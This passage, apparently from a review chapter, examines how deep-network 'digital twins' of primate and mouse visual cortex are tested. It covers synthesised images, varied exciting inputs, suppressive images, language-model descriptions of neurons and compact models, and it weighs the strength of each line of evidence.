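The reviewers' question applies to any model that researchers judge by how well it predicts responses to photographs. Suppose a neuron responds only to a feature *a*, so that *r* = *a*, and that in photographs a second feature *b* nearly always accompanies it, with a correlation of 0.9. For a face-selective neuron, *a* might be the outline of a face and *b* the texture of hair. Now compare two models, with both features scaled to have the same mean of zero and the same variance:

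Model 1: *r̂* = *a*

Model 2: *r̂* = 0.9*b*

Model 2 uses entirely the wrong feature, yet its predictions correlate at 0.9 with the neuron's responses. If noise limits the best possible score to 0.6, Model 1 scores 0.60 and Model 2 scores 0.54. Testing on new photographs does not distinguish the models, because the two features occur together there too. Synthesised images do distinguish them, because Model 2's image raises *b* but leaves *a* unchanged, and the neuron does not respond to it.

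Real models may well have this problem. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which hundreds of networks predict responses in higher visual areas with correlations within 0.1 of one another, despite large differences in design and training.

They tested two such models in the IT cortex of macaques, in regions with many neurons that respond to faces. One model used a standard ResNet-50, and the other used a version adversarially trained to classify photographs correctly despite small pixel changes designed to fool it. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

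The researchers then used feature accentuation, which starts from a real photograph and follows the model's gradient to strengthen or weaken the features the model uses to predict a neuron's response. They made 11 versions of each of ten photographs, with predicted responses rising in even steps from low to high. They showed these to the monkey the next day and correlated the predicted responses with the measured ones.

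At the five most reliable recording sites, the average correlation was 0.855 for images from the adversarially trained model and 0.470 for images from the standard one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The adversarially trained model mainly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one relied more on textures such as hair and fur. Ten hand-picked sites are a small sample, but the gap was large in both animals.

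The team also made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted weak firing. Wang's *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (2025) reports that firing rose when the adversarially trained model predicted a rise, and fell when only the standard model predicted one. Wang interprets this to mean that the two models share the features that matter most for photographs, and that the features found only in the standard model are more often spurious.

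Wang (2025) presented a larger version at the *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* in November, with five macaques, ten networks and recordings from V3 (an earlier visual area), V4 and IT. The networks included vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches instead of sweeping filters across it. All the models except those based on AlexNet, an older network, had similar accuracy on new photographs, but their accentuated images differed substantially. The adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer controlled the neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. Since these two architectures are quite different, the training seems to matter more here than the architecture.

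The full study followed in 2026. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes the same test at 11 target firing rates, some far outside the range the neurons reach with natural images. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) list the study's surprising findings, the first being that strong prediction does not ensure control. They look for an explanation in the regression step, which fits a network's features to a neuron's responses.

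Researchers have found similar gaps in people using functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, synthesised sounds for which a standard and an adversarially trained model made different predictions. The adversarially trained model predicted responses substantially better in every region of auditory cortex they tested, a difference that had not appeared at all with natural sounds.

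Synthetic images can even reverse the ranking of two models. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, AlexNet predicted the lower visual areas' responses to ordinary photographs better than a vision transformer did. With synthetic images, the transformer was better in both lower and higher areas, and by a wider margin.

Accuracy on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the right features, so the tests in living animals matter more than the 2019 model's score of 77.8%. Those tests checked the mouse model's predictions on images synthesised from the model itself, and the predictions held for most of the selected neurons. The tests were less demanding than feature accentuation in one respect, because they used images at the predicted peak rather than a series of steps towards it.

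The accentuation results have mixed implications for the V4 study. Willeke and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the kind of network that later did best at controlling neurons. But they chose it for its accuracy on photographs, and Wang's results show that equally accurate networks can produce quite different images. It remains unclear how much the V4 MEIs would change with another core, because accentuation starts from a photograph, whereas an MEI search starts from noise. Repeating the synthesis with several networks and showing the same neurons all the resulting images would answer the reviewers directly.

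## From exciting images to explanations of neurons

An MEI is the image that excites a neuron most. It does not show how quickly the response falls as the image changes, which changes barely affect the response, or which images push the neuron below its resting rate. An MEI alone therefore cannot distinguish a simple cell from a complex one.

In 2019 Walker and Sinz's team reported that the cells they had selected showed few obvious invariances, meaning changes to the stimulus that leave the response high. Their method was poorly suited to finding any, because the selection rules excluded ideal complex cells and because a search for the best image can arrive at the same one every time even if a continuous range of other images excites the cell nearly as much.

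### Searching along the ridge

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, published in February 2026, Zhiwei Ding, Dat Tran and colleagues looked for the ridge directly. They recorded from mouse V1 and trained networks much as in 2019, then synthesised 20 varied exciting inputs (VEIs) for each neuron. These images differ from one another as much as possible while all strongly exciting the neuron in the model.

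The search starts from 20 copies of the MEI with different noise added to each, and adjusts them together to minimise

*L* = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − *r*ᵢ/*r*_MEI, 0) − λ minᵢⱼ *d*(**I**ᵢ, **I**ⱼ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the predicted response to image **I**ᵢ, and *d* is the pixel distance between two images within the area the MEI covers. The first term penalises any image whose predicted response falls below 85% of the response to the MEI, and is zero once all 20 images are above that level. The second term rewards a larger distance between the two most similar images. Rewarding the average distance instead could have produced a few tight clusters far apart. The team ran the search with many values of λ and kept the largest value that left every image at 85% or more.

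The method gave the expected results on simulated neurons. The 20 VEIs of a simple cell were nearly identical Gabors, while those of a complex cell were Gabors with shifted stripes. The team used these two types to set the scale of a diversity index, from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell. Real V1 neurons formed a continuum between the two.

The researchers then showed the images to the mice. For 500 neurons in eight animals, a set of 20 VEIs evoked on average 75% of the response to the MEI, a statistically clear shortfall from the 85% the model had predicted. In two of the mice they also showed ten VEIs per neuron 20 times each, and estimated that a single VEI typically evokes between 64% and 73% of the MEI's response. The neurons are therefore somewhat less tolerant than the model predicts. Such responses are still rare, since in the model only 0.17% of 41 million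 patches of natural photographs exceeded 64% of the MEI's response.

To test whether VEIs excite a neuron merely because they resemble its MEI, Ding and colleagues made control images that were all closer to the MEI, pixel by pixel, than any of the VEIs. Some were distortions of the MEI in random directions and others were natural patches. In tests on 318 neurons, the distortions evoked 55% of the response to the VEIs, and the natural patches evoked 63%.

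This result also counts against the LN model. If all images have length 1, an LN neuron's MEI **m** is its filter, and

‖**I** − **m**‖² = 2 − 2 **m** · **I**

An image closer to the MEI must then have a larger product **m** · **I**, so an LN neuron would respond to the controls at least as strongly as to the VEIs. The real neurons responded more strongly to the VEIs, so their responses depend on the direction of a change to the image as well as its size.

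Another concern was that the VEIs might look alike to a mouse, whose eyesight is poor. The team trained a classifier to distinguish two of a neuron's VEIs using the activity of the whole recorded population. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The population therefore carries information about a difference that has little effect on the target neuron's response.

### A receptive field in two parts

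The VEIs of some neurons looked like pieces cut from different places in one texture. Many other neurons had a less familiar pattern, which the team calls bipartite invariance. One part of the image stayed the same in all 20 VEIs, while the rest varied like pieces of a texture.

To test this description, the researchers built new images from it:

VEI = *m*_V **T** + *m*_F **MEI**

The mask *m*_F keeps the fixed part of the MEI, and *m*_V fills the rest of the receptive field with a random piece of a texture **T**. The variable part sits where the original VEIs differed most, and the texture was optimised so that its pieces excited the model neuron.

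In the mice, these images evoked 86% of the response to the original VEIs. Images that filled the whole receptive field with texture evoked only 31%, so most of these neurons are not simply texture detectors. Blanking out the fixed part of the MEI reduced the response to 74%, and blanking out the variable part reduced it to 33%. Both parts contribute, but the variable part, which contains the texture, seems to contribute more.

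A neuron halfway between a simple and a complex cell might produce similar images. The team modelled that case by blending the MEI with a texture across the whole receptive field, rather than dividing the field in two. The blends matched the original VEIs less well and were less effective at exciting neurons. Electrode recordings from other mice gave similar measures of invariance, so the invariance is unlikely to be an artefact of calcium imaging.

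The function of the two parts is less certain. In about 77% of neurons the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part, and Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help to find the edges of objects. They filled the outlines of birds with one grating and the backgrounds with another, then ran the pictures through the model. For 99.1% of the V1 neurons, the most exciting picture contained a boundary, whereas most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating. This part of the work was done entirely in simulation, so it shows that boundaries excite the model neurons but does not show that a mouse uses the neurons to separate objects from their surroundings.

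For most of the tests in animals, the team picked neurons with high invariance. In five of the mice, it instead drew neurons at random from the about 79% of recorded neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted well. The team reports that the findings held there too. This sample is much broader than the one in 2019, although it still leaves out the neurons that the model predicts badly.

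### Relating invariance to wiring

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell becomes tolerant to shifts by combining the signals of several simple cells. Testing this idea requires knowing both the responses and the connections of the same neurons, which the MICrONS map provides for one mouse. But making the map destroyed that mouse's brain, so researchers cannot test VEIs on its neurons.

A digital twin can avoid this problem. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Eric Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) pooled more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching videos. They trained one shared core on about 66,000 neurons, froze it, and fitted only the rest of the model to each new animal. Models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour of its data to reach a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.65 in every animal tested,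 while models with the shared core needed less than half an hour.

Needing less data was important for the MICrONS mouse, because its 14 recording sessions supplied only 42 minutes of training data each on average. Across sessions, the shared core raised the median correlation from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. The model also worked on types of stimuli it had not been trained on. In other mice, its estimates of preferred orientation differed from direct measurements by a median of 4 degrees for the most sharply tuned neurons.

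Ding and colleagues ran still photographs through the twin of the MICrONS mouse, trained an ordinary still-image network on the twin's predictions, and used that network to synthesise VEIs. They tested this indirect route in three living mice, where the VEIs evoked 80% of the response to the MEI. However, the diversity indices from the direct and indirect routes correlated at only 0.46. The wiring analysis therefore depends on an index that is a rough measure for any single neuron.

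That analysis compares 706 pairs in which one of 19 neurons sends a synapse to another cell with 18,162 pairs in which the axon passed within 5 micrometres of the other cell's dendrite without connecting. Connected neurons had more similar VEIs than unconnected ones. The diversity index was on average 0.16 higher in the receiving neuron than in the sending one, and neurons with a lower index formed more synapses per unit of distance their axons travelled alongside other cells.

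The team takes this as evidence of a hierarchy of invariance within a single layer of V1. The direction of the effect fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea, but the effect is small. The index also rose in the unconnected pairs, by 0.14, so these 19 neurons were less invariant than their neighbours whether or not they connected to them. Only the remaining 0.02 relates to the synapses, and it just reaches statistical significance (*p* = 0.04). The link between low invariance and more synapses rests on 19 data points, and neither result shows that the connections produce the invariance.

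### Preferences that change, and images that suppress

A neuron's preferred stimulus can also depend on the animal's state. The 2019 network could not have detected this, because it let running and pupil size scale a neuron's responses without changing their pattern. In *State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity*, Franke, Willeke and colleagues (2022) fed both measures into the network along with the image. They showed mice scenes in green and ultraviolet, the two ranges of light that mouse cones detect.

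In the model, the shapes in the MEIs barely changed when a mouse became active, but their colour shifted towards ultraviolet. The team tested the MEIs of 150 neurons in vivo, and more than 65% of the neurons responded most strongly to their own MEI. They confirmed the colour shift separately by showing the mice simple flashed patterns. Eye drops that widened the pupil produced the shift even in mice sitting still. The researchers conclude that the wider pupil alone causes this change in V1's preferences, by letting in enough light to switch vision from the rods, which are sensitive to green light, to the cones.

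Reversing the search finds the images that a neuron responds to least. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) did this for macaque V1 and V4 in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. They focused on neurons that fire steadily even when the screen is grey, because a neuron already silent cannot show suppression. Such neurons were the majority in V4.

An ideal simple cell responds least to its preferred pattern with light and dark reversed, and an ideal complex cell has no particular pattern that it responds to least. The real neurons fitted neither description. Their least exciting images were as consistent as their most exciting ones, and differed from them in combinations of features such as orientation, texture and, in V4, colour. The features that excited one V4 neuron often suppressed another neuron.

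The team then placed natural images on a plane according to their similarity to a V4 neuron's most and least exciting images. A straight-line fit on this plane explained 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of steadily firing neurons, compared with 4% when random images replaced the two reference images. A description of these neurons should evidently include what suppresses them, but two reference images leave most of the variance unexplained.

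There is less evidence from animals here than for VEIs. For steadily firing neurons, the photograph that the model ranked lowest in a small test set usually evoked one of the weakest recorded responses, below the resting rate. Karantzas and colleagues tested the synthesised images only on other, independently trained models, not on the monkeys.

### Describing neurons in words

To explain a V4 neuron from 15 images that excite it, someone still has to decide what the images have in common. Researchers who study artificial networks have automated this step by having a language model write a description of each unit and then testing the description. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4.

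Their procedure has five steps:

1. The digital twin predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, and the team keeps the 15 highest and the 15 lowest.
2. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro writes a detailed caption for each photograph.
3. Gemini reads the captions and writes a short description of what excites or suppresses the neuron.
4. Gemini turns the description into prompts, and an image generator, Imagen 4.0, makes new pictures from them.
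5. The twin predicts the neuron's response to each picture, after a search for the best position, size and rotation.

Captions come first because language models compare many texts more reliably than many pictures. The instructions also specified visual terms rather than categories, such as "a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight" rather than "an eye".

A description of what excites a neuron passes if the predicted response to the best picture made from it is in the top 5% of the neuron's predicted responses to photographs. A description of what suppresses the neuron passes if that response is in the bottom 5%. The baseline is random photographs put through the same search over position, size and rotation.

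| Area and target | Neurons | Passed with pictures made from the description | Passed with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppression | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, excitation | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppression | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

Lad and colleagues offer two speculative reasons why suppression in V1 is harder to describe. Many different patterns may suppress one neuron, and both everyday language and image generators are imprecise about exact orientations and stripe widths.

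The 96.1% pass rate for V4 is impressive, but the threshold is loose. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 pictures, whereas the description came from the best 15. At a stricter 1% threshold, 84.4% of V4 neurons still passed and no random photograph did. Random photographs are also a weak baseline for testing whether a description is specific to one neuron. Karantzas and colleagues found that the images one neuron prefers often strongly excite others in the same area, so a vague description might do well for many neurons. Pictures made from another neuron's description would be a better comparison.

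The larger limitation is that no monkey saw the pictures. In an artificial network, researchers can feed a new image to the unit they are describing and read its exact activation, as often as they like. They can't do this with a biological neuron, so they used the twin both to choose the photographs and to score the results. If the twin relied on hair where the real neuron responds to the outline of a face, Gemini would describe hair, the generator would draw it, and the twin would score the pictures highly even though the description was accurate only for the twin.

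There is some reason to trust the V4 twin, because it uses the same adversarially trained network as the V4 inception loops, whose synthetic images did excite real neurons. Lad and colleagues also kept only neurons that the twin predicted well, which in V4 was 52% of those recorded. But they acknowledge that the captioning model, the image generator, the twin and the photographs all share similar training data, and that their results could agree for that reason. They call experiments in animals an essential next step. These would need no new technique, since a V4 loop can already run within one recording session.

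### Making the model small enough to read

A verbal description names the features that matter but doesn't explain how a neuron could compute them. The digital twin performs such a computation, but it is spread over millions of numbers. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, says in *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (The Public's Radio) that researchers are "very impoverished" in their understanding of how such AI systems work, much as they are with the brain.

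In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) therefore built a large network that accurately predicts the responses of macaque V4 neurons, then compressed it into much smaller networks whose computation they could follow step by step. For one model neuron that detects dots, they worked out how the network combines the outputs of its earlier filters into a selective response, and used this to form a hypothesis about the circuit behind real dot-selective neurons. They also greatly compressed models of V1 and IT cortex, which suggests that predicting a single neuron's responses does not require a very large network.

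A compact model explains a neuron more completely than an MEI or a sentence does, because it specifies a response to every image and the steps that lead to it. But it can still be wrong about the brain, because compression may preserve the large model's mistakes and different circuits can produce the same responses. Showing a monkey more images can expose the mistakes. To find out whether the brain uses the same circuit as the model, experimenters would have to record from or interfere with the cells that provide input to the V4 neuron.
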